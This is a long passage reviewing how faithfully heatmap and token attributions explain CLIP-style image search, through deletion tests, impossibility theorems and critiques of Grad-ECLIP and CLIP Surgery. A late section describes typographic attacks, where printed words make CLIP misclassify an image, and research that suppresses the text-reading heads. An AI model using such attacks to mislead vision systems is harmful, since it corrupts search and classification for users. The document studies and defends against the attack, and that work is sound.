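Suppose four masked versions of the mug photo have sums of 0.12, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.03, and the model scores them 0.29, 0.25, 0.21 and 0.22. The explanation has the last two the wrong way round. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for unrelated orders, is

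ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

where m is the number of versions and d is the difference between a version's two ranks.

On 1,000 image-text pairs from MS COCO, with CLIP ViT-B/32, the methods compared with FIxLIP, including GAME, Grad-ECLIP and integrated Jacobians, had a correlation of only about 0.5. If both sets of numbers followed bell curves, an explanation with that correlation would order about two in three pairs of masked versions correctly, compared with one in two by chance.

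That is a weak result for a display that people read as an account of the score, although some of these methods weren't built for so strict a test. Grad-ECLIP computes its word scores and image map separately, possibly on different scales, so adding them may not make sense. GAME and Grad-ECLIP also set negative values to zero, so they can't predict that hiding a patch will raise the score. FIxLIP again benefits from fitting its numbers to masked inputs.

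The clipping also matters outside the test. In deletion experiments, Baniecki and colleagues found that FIxLIP identifies inputs whose removal strengthens the match, which the gradient-based methods failed to do. In a search, those inputs are the words and regions that lower an image's ranking.

### Heat in the right place

Many papers judge an overlay by whether its heat falls on the object named in the text. Li and colleagues test the explainability of CLIP Surgery this way. One of their measures is the average heat on the object minus the average heat on the background, on a scale from −100 to 100. For COCO photos and ViT-B/16, CLIP's plain similarity map scores −23, so the background is brighter than the object, while CLIP Surgery scores 35. CLIP Surgery also raises the overlap between the highlighted area and the object's outline from 10% to 35%.

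These are large improvements in finding objects, but they don't show that CLIP's score depends on the highlighted pixels. Zhao and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same methods and got mixed results. The localisation measures in the table use 12,419 ImageNet photos with outlines.

| Measure | CLIP Surgery | Grad-ECLIP | MaskCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels correctly marked as object or background | 75.5% | 70.6% | 71.8% |
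| Overlap with the outline | 34.7% | 28.7% | 24.8% |
| Brightest pixel on the object | 57.6% | 89.0% | 40.4% |
| Share of heat on the object | 39.8% | 60.0% | 14.1% |
| Insertion, ImageNet (higher is better) | 0.383 | 0.384 | 0.334 |
| Deletion, ImageNet (lower is better) | 0.312 | 0.246 | 0.285 |
| IMD, image search | −0.037 | 0.033 | 0.010 |

CLIP Surgery is best at covering the object and ties with Grad-ECLIP on insertion, but it does clearly worse on deletion. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its nearly uniform heat across the object. Adding the hottest pixels first soon reveals enough of the object for CLIP to recognise it. But when the deletion test removes the hottest pixels first, it may remove many from the plain side of a mug before it reaches the handle. MaskCLIP, by contrast, puts only 14% of its heat on the object but comes second in the image search test.

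An experiment by Moeller and colleagues supports the same point. They removed or added the patches that each method rated highest, left the caption unchanged, and measured the area under the curve of similarity scores, using a random patch order for comparison. The table shows these areas beside the localisation results for OpenAI's CLIP on COCO.

| Order of patches | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Brightest patch inside the object's box |
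|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 16.33 | 24.43 | 79.0% |
| InteractionLIME | 20.25 | 20.58 | 34.9% |
| Random | 20.47 | 20.47 | not reported |
| Cosines of earlier vectors | 20.91 | 20.60 | 38.1% |
| Interaction-CAM | 21.04 | 20.47 | 54.6% |
| Cosines of final vectors | 23.97 | 16.24 | 21.4% |

Interaction-CAM finds the right box more than half of the time, yet removing the patches it scores highest lowers the model's score no faster than removing patches at random. This may be partly because the box test concerns one word, while the deletion test concerns the score of the whole caption. Still, localisation accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to how Interaction-CAM performs in the deletion test.

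The map made from the cosines of the final vectors does much worse than chance. Removing the patches that most resemble the words lowers the score less than removing patches at random. This map is the easiest to compute and perhaps the most intuitive. Its poor result fits Li and colleagues' finding that such maps favour the background.

### Are masked images a fair test?

Hooker and colleagues objected in 2019 that deletion and insertion tests feed the model inputs unlike anything in its training data. If CLIP fails to find a photo with a third of its pixels missing, the cause could be the missing mug or the strange pattern of holes. This can also distort comparisons between methods, because a speckled map leaves scattered gaps while a smooth map leaves one large hole, and CLIP may handle one kind of damage better than the other.

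One way to reduce this problem is to remove less of the input. Baniecki and colleagues keep about 70% of the words and patches visible, but the photo still has holes where patches were removed.

Moeller and colleagues answer the objection for text by swapping one object in a caption for another instead of removing parts of the input, so the changed caption still reads naturally. Realistic changes to images are harder to make because an image editor may alter other details as well. The caption test is also less demanding than a deletion curve, since it checks only whether the attribution falls along with the score.

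Context is a separate problem. Sammani and colleagues studied models that rate how similar two images are and found that hiding a region of one image may barely change the score, because its surroundings are enough for a match. The same could happen in a search for "mug" if the photo also shows a saucer, a spoon and steam. A small drop in the score would then show that CLIP can match the photo to the query without the mug, but not that it made no use of the mug when it was visible. Sammani and colleagues hide random areas in both images at once, using 100 pairs of masks that cover 10% to 30% of each image. For a text query, the nearest equivalent is to hide words and patches together, as FIxLIP does.

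Another check, proposed by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, changes the model instead of the input. It replaces the trained weights with random numbers and draws the overlay again. If the overlay hardly changes, it can't be showing what the model learned and may just be tracing the edges in the picture. A quick version for search keeps the model and changes the query. Raw attention and Rollout fail this version because neither uses the query.

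But passing such a check is only a minimum requirement. The cosine grid of final vectors should pass easily, because it depends on both the query and the trained weights, yet it did worse than a random order in the deletion test.

### What an attribution can't predict

An attribution can meet strict mathematical requirements and still fail to answer a user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a group of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular form of Shapley values.

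Suppose the only thing that varies in a photo is how red the mug is, from 0 (grey) upwards. The actual photo has a redness of 1, and the baseline input is the grey mug. Two models give these invented scores:

| Redness | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 1 (the photo) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.1 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Integrated gradients gives redness the same value in both models, 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. A user who sees this positive number might conclude that a slightly redder mug would score higher, which is true only for Model 1. Conversely, two models can give the same scores to the photo and slight variations of it, yet receive different attributions because they score the distant grey mug differently.

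The theorem covers attributions that are complete and linear. "Complete" means that the values add up to the score minus the baseline's score (or the baselines' average score, if there are several). "Linear" here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature must receive the value it would get if its function were the whole model. This is a narrower meaning than the one used for subtracting two charts.

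There are also conditions on the inputs and the models. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The possible models must include ones that behave in any given way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this last condition.

Now take any rule that guesses the model's behaviour from the attribution, such as "a positive value means that more red raises the score". Its sensitivity is the chance that it detects a behaviour when the model has it, and its specificity is the chance that it doesn't report the behaviour when the model lacks it, both for the least favourable model. Under the conditions above,

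specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better result than tossing a coin, which achieves a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each, or always answering yes, which achieves a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

The theorem concerns the worst case over many possible models, so an attribution might still be informative for one particular trained network. It also doesn't contradict the totals, since integrated gradients does divide up the difference from the baseline. It doesn't rule out other methods, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. Grad-ECLIP and GAME fall outside the theorem because their values don't add up to the score, but that isn't evidence that they predict the effect of a change any better.

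To test whether attributions work better on real networks than in the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing on both tasks. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

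The image result may not apply to overlays in search tools. The test treated each pixel as a feature and changed one pixel at a time by up to a tenth of its range, while an overlay is meant to highlight regions of hundreds of pixels. The networks were also image classifiers, not dual encoders. Moeller and colleagues still cite the theorem as a reason for caution about their own attributions, especially for predicting what would happen if a feature changed.

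Attributing the score difference between two images, A and B, has the same problem, because a positive value for "red" doesn't guarantee that a slightly stronger red would widen A's lead. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of defining the question precisely and then running the model many times. For a search engine, this means editing the query or the image and ranking again.

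A newer theorem applies to claims about models in general, not to explanations of a single fixed model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. The proof needs only the Rashomon property, which means that equally good models exist that use the features differently. If one model relies mainly on a mug's handle and an equally good one on its rim, a ranking that is faithful to each has to change between them. Retraining a search model could therefore change its explanations even if the search results stayed just as good.

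### Which models have these tests covered?

Most of these results come from small CLIP models. Zhao and colleagues ran their deletion tests on ViT-B/16. Baniecki and colleagues ran theirs on ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and the smallest of the SigLIP 2 models they used. They found that explanations became less faithful as the number of patches grew. In their test with four photos in one image, smaller models were also generally easier to explain than larger ones. Explanations may therefore be less faithful for the larger encoders that a search engine would now use than the results on small CLIP models suggest.

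The methods don't always carry over to other models unchanged, either. SigLIP 2 has no summary token among its patches, and instead uses a separate pooling layer at the end of the image encoder to collect information from them. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) therefore adapts GAME, MaskCLIP and Grad-ECLIP to this design. Its version of Grad-ECLIP keeps the loosened weights, on the grounds that attention is typically sparse in SigLIP 2 as well. These adaptations are in effect new methods, so the originals' scores on CLIP are not evidence that the adaptations work.

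For search models built on large multimodal networks, the available tests often measure something other than the cosine similarity used to rank images. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies deletion and insertion to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about pictures, with 1,000 images from each of three datasets. It removes 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels and records the probability the model still assigns to its original written answer. On COCO captions, the paper's own method had a lower deletion score than the next best by 5.5%, 4.8% and 2.6% at the three levels. Qwen3-VL-Embedding comes from the same family, but it is trained to produce a single useful vector and may rely on different parts of the picture.

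The computation required is one obstacle to testing such models. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) points out that each masked image may have to pass through a visual encoder, a stage that combines image and text, and word-by-word generation. An embedding model doesn't generate text, and a deletion test needs only its vectors, so the test also works through closed interfaces. With 100 steps in each direction, one overlay takes 200 image encodings, and a check of 100 overlays takes 20,000. A developer who runs such a check should continue the curves to the end and include a random order as a baseline, so that a score of zero means chance performance.

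## Do some methods explain an altered model?

Grad-ECLIP, the method behind InfoCIR's overlays, changes one of CLIP's attention layers before it draws the map. Cui and Fan argue that the map therefore explains the changed model rather than CLIP. They develop competing methods and wrote their critique after reviewers kept asking them for comparisons with Grad-ECLIP, but most of their case is based on algebra and on scores that others can recompute.

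### An attention gradient by another route

Zhao and colleagues present Grad-ECLIP as an alternative to methods that rely on attention maps. At its core is the sum Σ_c w_c u_i,c, which weights the channels of patch i's value vector by the slopes w_c = ∂s/∂o_c. Cui and Fan's proof that this sum is itself the gradient of the attention map is short. The summary token's attention output is

o_c = Σ_i a_i u_i,c

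so raising the attention a_i slightly raises o_c by u_i,c times as much. By the chain rule,

∂s/∂a_i = Σ_c (∂s/∂o_c)(∂o_c/∂a_i) = Σ_c w_c u_i,c

In the earlier example, the mug patch had the value vector (3, 1) and the slopes were (0.04, −0.02). Raising the patch's attention by 0.01 changes o by (0.03, 0.01), which raises the score by 0.0012 − 0.0002 = 0.001. This equals the attention increase of 0.01 times the mug's inner sum of 0.10.

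Cui and Fan also computed the maps both ways for 1,000 ImageNet photos and ran deletion and insertion tests. The accuracies never differed by more than 0.6 percentage points, and they attributed the differences to rounding and to the random values that replace deleted pixels.

The slope measures the effect of changing one attention weight while the others stay fixed. In the real layer, the weights sum to 1, so attention to the mug can rise only if attention to something else falls.

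### One head instead of twelve

The last layer of CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder has twelve attention heads. Each head has a twelfth of the channels and its own softmax, so the heads can attend to different patches. *Quantifying Interpretability in CLIP Models with Concept Consistency* measures how specialised the heads are by scoring how strongly each one aligns with a particular concept.

Grad-ECLIP merges the attention heads into one, so a single softmax sets the attention for all the channels. Suppose a layer has two heads and an image has two patches, a mug and a table. The first head's scaled products of query and key are 4 for the mug and 0 for the table, so it gives the mug 98% of its attention. The second head's are 0 and 3, so it gives the table 95%. Merging adds the two heads' products and divides the sums by √2, because the merged head has twice as many channels. The results are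 2.83 for the mug and 2.12 for the table, so every channel gets 67% mug and 33% table. Later steps in the network were trained with information about the table in the second head's channels, but two-thirds of the information there now comes from the mug.

Cui and Fan took two matching image-text pairs, (a) and (b), and scored every combination of image and text with both the original and altered models. The scores are cosines multiplied by 100.

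| Text and model | Image (a) | Image (b) | Lead of the matching image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (a), original | 29.10 | 16.26 | 12.84 |
| Text (a), altered | 17.55 | 22.53 | −4.98 |
| Text (b), original | 14.11 | 35.06 | 20.95 |
| Text (b), altered | 15.71 | 17.50 | 1.79 |

For text (a), the altered model reverses the ranking, so a user who wants to know why image (a) came first would get an overlay from a model that ranks image (b) first. For text (b), the order stays the same, but the lead shrinks by more than 90%.

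Two pairs may not be typical, so Cui and Fan also tested the altered models on 10,000 photos from ImageNet-V2, where CLIP must pick one of 1,000 class names for each photo.

| Model | First choice correct | Correct class in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 55.90% | 83.39% |
| Last image layer merged | 2.22% | 5.23% |
| Last text layer merged | 51.93% | 80.50% |
| Last eight text layers merged | 31.29% | 57.38% |

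The objection is most serious for overlays, because the altered model behind them can barely recognise objects. Grad-ECLIP's word scores use the last eight text layers, and the altered model behind those scores is much worse than CLIP but still works.

### How much does the merge change the map?

Merging can change the map less than it changes the scores. The altered layer receives the same input as the original, so it has the same value vectors and the same query and key vectors, which determine the loosened attention weights. Merging changes only the attention output o, which affects the map through the slopes w_c. If everything between o and the score were linear, as Grad-ECLIP's derivation roughly assumes, the slopes would be the same for every o. The altered model could then rank the images in reverse order and still produce the same map as the original.

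The remaining steps are not linear, so the slopes can still change. Zhao and colleagues disclose the single-head step directly below their attention formula and compare the two versions in pictures. The multi-head overlay also highlights some of the surroundings of the dog or car named in the text. They prefer the single-head map because it concentrates on the object, but this only makes the map more plausible, since the original CLIP may have used the surroundings. A deletion score for the multi-head version would have been a better basis for choosing, but they don't report one.

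Cui and Fan's proof also points to a way to avoid the merge. In the original layer, each head has its own attention weight for patch i, and the slope with respect to that weight is the same sum limited to that head's channels. Adding the twelve slopes gives the full sum, with every w_c taken from the unaltered model. This still takes one backward pass.

*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) does something similar. It computes the gradient of the attention map for each head, sets negative values to zero and averages the rest. In deletion tests on ImageNet, LeGrad outperformed Grad-CAM and attention propagation, so a gradient method can do well without merging heads. But LeGrad makes its own substitution, explaining intermediate scores that CLIP doesn't use to rank images. It computes one for each layer by averaging the token vectors and comparing the average with the text.

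### Recomputed attention

Cui and Fan's second objection is to the loosened weights λ, which replace the softmax attention. Their example has a query vector q = [1, 0] and two patches with keys k₁ = [0.8, 0.6] and k₂ = [1.414, 1.414].

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw product q · k | 0.8 | 1.414 |
| Softmax attention | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Length of k | 1 | 2 |
| Cosine of q and k | 0.8 | 0.707 |
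| Cosine rescaled from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 |

The raw products favour patch 2, which receives most of the attention. Dividing by the lengths of the keys favours patch 1, and the rescaling then removes patch 2 from the map altogether. (Cui and Fan print a value of about 8.60 for patch 1, but rescaling from 0 to 1 can't produce a number above 1. The reversal holds either way.)

The example applies to the procedure as Cui and Fan describe it. The formula that Zhao and colleagues print rescales the raw products without dividing by length, which would give patch 1 a weight of 0 and patch 2 a weight of 1. Rescaling can exaggerate differences but never reverse them. Implementing the formula could therefore produce a different map from following Cui and Fan's procedure. Dravilas and colleagues wrote their adaptation for InfoCIR from scratch, and they do not mention dividing by length or merging heads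 when they describe the overlay, so a user would have to check the public source code.

Even without a reversal, Cui and Fan object that λ gives little weight to where the model actually attended. This leaves mostly the gradient, which shows where more attention would raise the score. Suppose a mug patch has a gradient of 0.10 in two images but gets 90% of the attention in one and 1% in the other. Multiplying gradient by attention gives 0.09 and 0.001. With λ, both patches could be equally bright if each is the best match for the summary token's query in its own image. A user could then mistake a region that received almost no attention for one that the model relied on.

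Test results are mixed on whether λ helps. In the ImageNet tests that Cui and Fan ran to check their proof, the average insertion accuracy minus the average deletion accuracy was 0.16 with λ and 0.21 without it, so the map was more faithful without the recomputed attention. They don't comment on this result, although it supports their case better than the two vectors do. Zhao and colleagues found a small advantage for λ on a sample fifty times as large. λ also helped in Cui and Fan's deletion test for words.

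### Can good predictions justify the map?

Zhao and colleagues' main defence is that Grad-ECLIP beat its rivals in most deletion and insertion tests. These results would be weak evidence if they came from the altered model, but the tests evidently used the original. Zhao and colleagues describe feeding the changed images "into CLIP", and accuracy in their ImageNet insertion test averages 38%, while the altered model names only about 2% of photos correctly. Cui and Fan's tests start from an accuracy of 71%, which suggests that they used the original model too.

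The map comes from the altered network but is tested on the original, so the results are evidence that the highlighted pixels matter to CLIP. Explanation methods often rely on a stand-in for the model; LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the original's outputs. Cui and Fan accept such stand-ins if training has made them behave like the original, but object that Grad-ECLIP reuses CLIP's parameters in a different structure without retraining.

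Their condition makes sense for a stand-in whose outputs are meant to match the original's. Grad-ECLIP uses the altered model only to obtain slopes, so that model's poor accuracy is a warning sign but doesn't prove that the map is wrong. The tests support only the claim that, on average, removing the regions Grad-ECLIP highlights hurts CLIP's performance more than removing the regions most other methods highlight. They don't show that CLIP reached its score in the way the derivation describes, or that the map is reliable for a particular image. Neither paper reports whether the maps do worse when the altered model reverses the ranking. A developer could find out by running deletion tests separately on the pairs the altered model reverses and the pairs it leaves in order.

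Cui and Fan also point out that Grad-ECLIP would give the altered model the same map as the original, since it merges the heads anyway. They call it absurd for two such different models to share an explanation. That objection goes too far for a single score, because an overlay contains little information and two different models could both rely on the mug. The argument is much stronger for a ranking. The original model puts image (a) first for text (a) and the altered model puts image (b) first, but Grad-ECLIP gives both models the same pair of overlays, so the overlays can't explain the order.

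### Should a worse model get a worse-looking map?

Cui and Fan propose two principles. An explanation should be faithful to the original model, which few people would dispute, and it should align with the model's performance. They find it unreasonable that the altered model gives a matching pair a low score while its heatmap looks excellent.

The second principle is doubtful because a faithful map of a bad model can look good. Suppose a model matches "mug" with the mug in every photo but adds 0.10 to the score of any photo with a watermark. It will rank unmarked photos of mugs too low, yet a faithful overlay for one of them should still highlight the mug. Conversely, a model that finds snowboards by looking for snow may perform well on most collections, but its overlays should look wrong. A low score can also produce a good-looking map, because the usual rescaling hides how high the score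 is.

The principle contains a sound idea, that the map should change if the model starts to rely on something else. But this already follows from faithfulness, without anyone having to judge whether the new map looks better or worse. The distinction matters beyond Grad-ECLIP because Cui and Fan say they have used the second principle to identify two other explanation methods as erroneous.

### CLIP Surgery's second path

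Zhao and colleagues criticise CLIP Surgery for modifying CLIP's architecture, which they say makes the explanation less interpretable. Li and colleagues, who developed CLIP Surgery, say that methods with extra layers or fine-tuning don't explain the original CLIP. Both groups thus endorse something like Cui and Fan's first principle, though both compute their own maps from changed layers.

CLIP Surgery runs its rebuilt attention layers in a second path beside the original network. Li and colleagues tested the parts of this design separately on the PASCAL Context photos, again measuring the heat on the object minus the heat on the background:

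| Version | Object minus background |
|---|---|
| Plain similarity map | −16.7 |
| New attention in the last layer only | 29.1 |
| New attention in several layers, no second path | −7.7 |
| New attention in several layers, second path | 32.3 |
| The same, without feed-forward blocks | 34.3 |

Without the second path, each changed layer would pass its output to the next, and the model would become unstable. The second path lets the original layers receive their usual inputs, so CLIP's scores and rankings stay exactly the same. CLIP Surgery therefore avoids the rank reversal that Cui and Fan found in Grad-ECLIP's altered model. But the overlay shows how closely patches resemble the query based on the second path's final vectors, which the search engine never uses to rank images.

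Li and colleagues left out the feed-forward blocks partly because these blocks push the image's vector away from the correct label. That may be a good reason to remove them when outlining objects, but it is a reason to keep them in an explanation, because a block that lowers an image's score is part of why the image ranks where it does.

An altered model can also perform better than the original. CLIP Surgery's other step subtracts what labels have in common. When Li and colleagues applied it to CLIP's whole-image features in a test of naming several objects per photo, average precision rose from 47.1% to 52.6%. A clean overlay may thus show an ability that the search engine's own scores lack. Li and colleagues also note that the subtraction preserves the order of labels within one image but shifts scores between images. An image search ranks images by comparing those scores.

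## What does a highlight say about the model's reasons?

When an overlay is bright in an odd place, the method may have marked a region that hardly affects the score, or the region may really affect the score because the model has learned something unwanted. An overlay that looks sensible can be just as ambiguous. The overlay alone rarely shows which explanation is right, but changing the image or the query often does. The right change depends on what is highlighted.

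### The background lights up

Suppose someone searches for "red mug" and the overlay on the top result highlights the blank wall behind the mug. This is normal for a map that compares the final patch vectors with the query, and Li and colleagues call it "opposite visualization". Across five CLIP image encoders and four sets of photos, the background was highlighted more strongly on average than the object in all 20 combinations. Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 had the same problem on all four sets, while attention propagation highlighted the object slightly more than the background.

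They trace the problem to the attention layers, because CLIP isn't trained to make related patches attend to each other. A patch can therefore draw mostly on unrelated parts of the picture, and its final vector may no longer describe what is at its own position. This is a fault in the explanation, because CLIP doesn't use the final patch vectors to compute the score.

Another cause also affects maps based on attention. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that about 2% of the patches in some large vision transformers end up with vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers sit mostly on plain background. To find out what they contain, the researchers trained simple classifiers on single patch vectors from DINOv2, a model trained on images without text:

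| Task | Ordinary patch | Outlier patch |
|---|---|---|
| Name the patch's position | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Name the type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Name the type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% |

An outlier patch in an empty sky thus holds little information about its own position but a lot about the aircraft elsewhere in the photo. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the model reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole picture. They saw the same outliers in OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. A bright spot in the sky can therefore correctly show where the summary token got its information and still mislead readers into thinking that the sky mattered.

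Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers in one OpenCLIP model to a small number of neurons. They could move the outliers to any patches they chose by editing the activity of those neurons. When they moved the outliers to an extra token outside the image, the spots disappeared from the attention maps and accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. When they silenced the neurons instead, accuracy fell by about 20%. The model's accuracy therefore depends on storing this information, but the information doesn't have to be stored in image patches.

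If the map highlights a wall, a developer can mask the wall and score the image again, but what this tests depends on the kind of mask. Painting over the wall with another plain surface tests whether its appearance contributed to the score. Blocking attention to the wall's patches, as Concept Cluster Importance does, could lower the score even if the wall's appearance didn't matter, because it also cuts off any information about the mug that the model had stored in those patches. A quicker first check is to redraw the map for an unrelated query. If the wall is still highlighted, the highlight has little to do with the words in the query.

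Darcet and colleagues' remedy is to train models with a few spare tokens, called registers, that take over the storage. The maps become much smoother, but not necessarily more faithful. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that the summary token may then get its information from the registers instead of the patches. If so, a clean heatmap over the patches would cover less of what determines the score.

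### The surroundings light up

Sometimes the model does rely on the background, which may explain many of the clearest failures in the object-box tests by Moeller and colleagues. They sorted about 200 failures by hand for each of three CLIP models. In all three, about half came from scenes whose objects usually appear together. In other failures, the highlight spilled over the edge of the box, which is a slight disagreement with the human annotators. Hidden objects, unusual scenes and real misidentifications accounted for only a small share.

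They suspect that contrastive training does too little to make a model distinguish such objects, but a poor explanation method could produce the same highlights.

Agarwal and colleagues ran a more direct test. They took 50 photos from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to put every object in 20 new settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 24 percentage points less accurate on the resulting 33,000 images than on the originals. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The editor may have damaged some objects, so the new backgrounds may not account for the whole drop.

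They then used Concept Cluster Importance to sort the errors. For each wrong answer, they drew the map for the class CLIP chose and compared it with outlines of the object and the background. The background drove 9.1% of the errors on ordinary ImageNet photos and 15.6% of those on the moved objects. Confusion between lookalikes, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang, was much more common, at 46.6% of the ImageNet errors. The deletion test for image search on COCO, where a lower score is better, gives some reason to trust these maps: Concept Cluster Importance scored 0.065 and Grad-ECLIP 0.125.

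Still, the maps seem to understate the problem. CLIP got 52.2% of the moved objects right, so 15.6% of its errors is about 7.5% of all the images. Even if the move caused every one of those errors, they would explain less than a third of the 24-point fall. One likely reason is that a heatmap can only mark what is in the picture. If CLIP used to recognise a bird partly by the water around it, and the water is gone, the map for the wrong answer may well highlight the bird, and it can't show that the water is missing.

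This problem persists in newer models. In the four SigLIP 2 models that Agarwal and colleagues tested, the background caused 20% to 36% of the errors on the moved objects, compared with 14% to 18% in 13 of the other 14 models. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because they designed their method around CLIP's summary token, which SigLIP 2 lacks. When they also made the object smaller, the share rose in all 18 models, to between 28% and 51%. Heat on the background therefore deserves more attention when the object is small.

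For a single search result, the check is to move the object to a new background, and preferably also to remove it from the old one. Here are invented scores for the query "snowboard":

| Background | With a snowboard | Without a snowboard |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Lawn | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The board adds 0.04 to the score and the snow adds 0.07. An overlay that is brightest on the snow would therefore be faithful to the model, and the error would be in the model, which ranks an empty slope above a snowboard on a lawn. If the snowboard had scored 0.29 on the lawn too, the same overlay would have been unfaithful.

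### Writing in the picture

CLIP can also match a query with words printed in the image. In one example from Baniecki and colleagues, FIxLIP finds that the strongest interaction is between the text token "doll" and an image patch that reads "dollar". They comment that the model could be called right for the wrong reasons. An ordinary overlay would highlight the writing, and a token chart would show a high score for "doll", but neither would show the interaction between them.

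The link is an estimate for one photo, so it needs a test. An obvious test is to cover the writing and score the image again. Covering an equally large area without writing shows how much of any drop in score comes from the cover itself. A more precise test is to replace "dollar" with an unrelated word in the same lettering. If the score drops as much as it did when the writing was covered, the letters mattered, not just the presence of a sign.

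In a typographic attack, someone adds a misleading word to an image, and that word can easily override the rest of the picture. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) show a cat that CLIP takes for a goose because the word "Goose" is printed across it. They also identified which attention heads carry information about this kind of text.

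Researchers trained a small network to break down the output of each head in the last fifth of the layers into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They gave each feature two scores. The first measures how similar the images that activate the feature are. A feature for mallards responds to pictures that look alike, while a feature for text responds to unrelated pictures that contain similar words. For the second, they pasted text into images at known places and measured how much of the feature's attribution fell on the text. The two scores largely agreed about which heads respond to text.

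In those heads, the summary token's attention was redirected from the patches to itself, so the heads could no longer pass on anything from the picture. The table gives average accuracy over five OpenCLIP models, with the heads chosen by the second score. The last three sets contain misleading text.

| Images | Unchanged model | Reading heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos (ImageNet-100) | 81.5% | 81.1% |
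| RTA-100 | 55.1% | 70.8% |
| Disentangling | 45.6% | 75.8% |
| PAINT | 55.1% | 71.6% |

Much of the misreading therefore passes through heads that CLIP barely needs for recognising ordinary objects. As another check, a search developer can suppress those heads and rank the images again. If the photo with "dollar" drops while photos of real dolls keep their places, the writing probably raised its rank. The image stays intact, so the result doesn't depend on how the model processes a mask. But this check requires access to the network's weights, and Liu and colleagues tested it on classification, not search.

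Using the writing in an image isn't always a fault, either. Someone who searches for a brand or a street name wants the model to use it. Whether it is an error depends on the purpose of the search, and the overlay can look the same either way.

### The right objects light up

A search for "man on horse" returns a photo of a rider, and the overlay covers both the man and the horse. The overlay for "horse on man" might look just as good on the same photo. If a text encoder ignored word order completely, it would produce the same vector for both queries. The scores and overlays would then be identical, and no display could reveal that the encoder had missed who was on top.

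Real encoders produce different vectors for different word orders, but the difference can be tiny. Suppose the photo scores 0.300 for "man on horse" and 0.298 for "horse on man". Word order then accounts for 0.002, less than 1% of the score, which is too little to see in a heatmap's colours. Token scores don't help much either, because both queries contain the same three words and word order has no bar of its own. A short bar for "on" could mean that the model ignores the relation, or that it stores the relation at the last word's position.

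Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, tried to make such failures visible with Grad-CAM. In a picture of a red square and a green circle, the map for "a green circle" highlights the circle. The map for "a green square", which isn't in the picture, highlights both shapes. In a photo of a dog behind a flower pot, the map for "a dog" highlights the snout, face and paws, but the map for "a dog behind a pot" is scattered over the dog, the pot and the background. They conclude that CLIP detects colours and shapes without binding them together.

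That conclusion may be right, but the maps are weak evidence for it. There are only a few, all from one model. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also describe taking them from the image encoder's final layer, where the patches can no longer affect the score. And even a model that binds colors to shapes perfectly could reasonably highlight both a green circle and a red square, since each matches half of "a green square". The test of binding is whether a picture with a real green square would score higher.

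Score-based tests address that question. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of images and captions that differ in which object has which attribute. The table shows how often CLIP retrieved the right image for both captions, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. The last column shows results for a version that leaves the encoders unchanged but compares image regions with text segments.

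| Attribute | Ordinary CLIP score | Regions matched with text segments |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 5.3% | 81.5% |
| Material | 2.7% | 22.7% |
| Size | 8.1% | 16.2% |
| Quantity | 7.8% | 14.5% |

Ordinary CLIP scores so far below chance because the same image often ranks first in both searches, an effect of the shared-content offset. For colour, the same encoders do well when they receive the parts separately, so the information is available, but comparing one image vector with one text vector uses it poorly. *BindCLIP* (2026) cites earlier evidence for a similar view, that each vector still contains the binding and the loss occurs when the model aligns images with texts. An overlay that highlights the red object for "red" can therefore be accurate about that region even when the model ranks the wrong image first. For material, size and quantity, matching regions isn't enough to reach chance,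 so the comparison is probably not the only problem.

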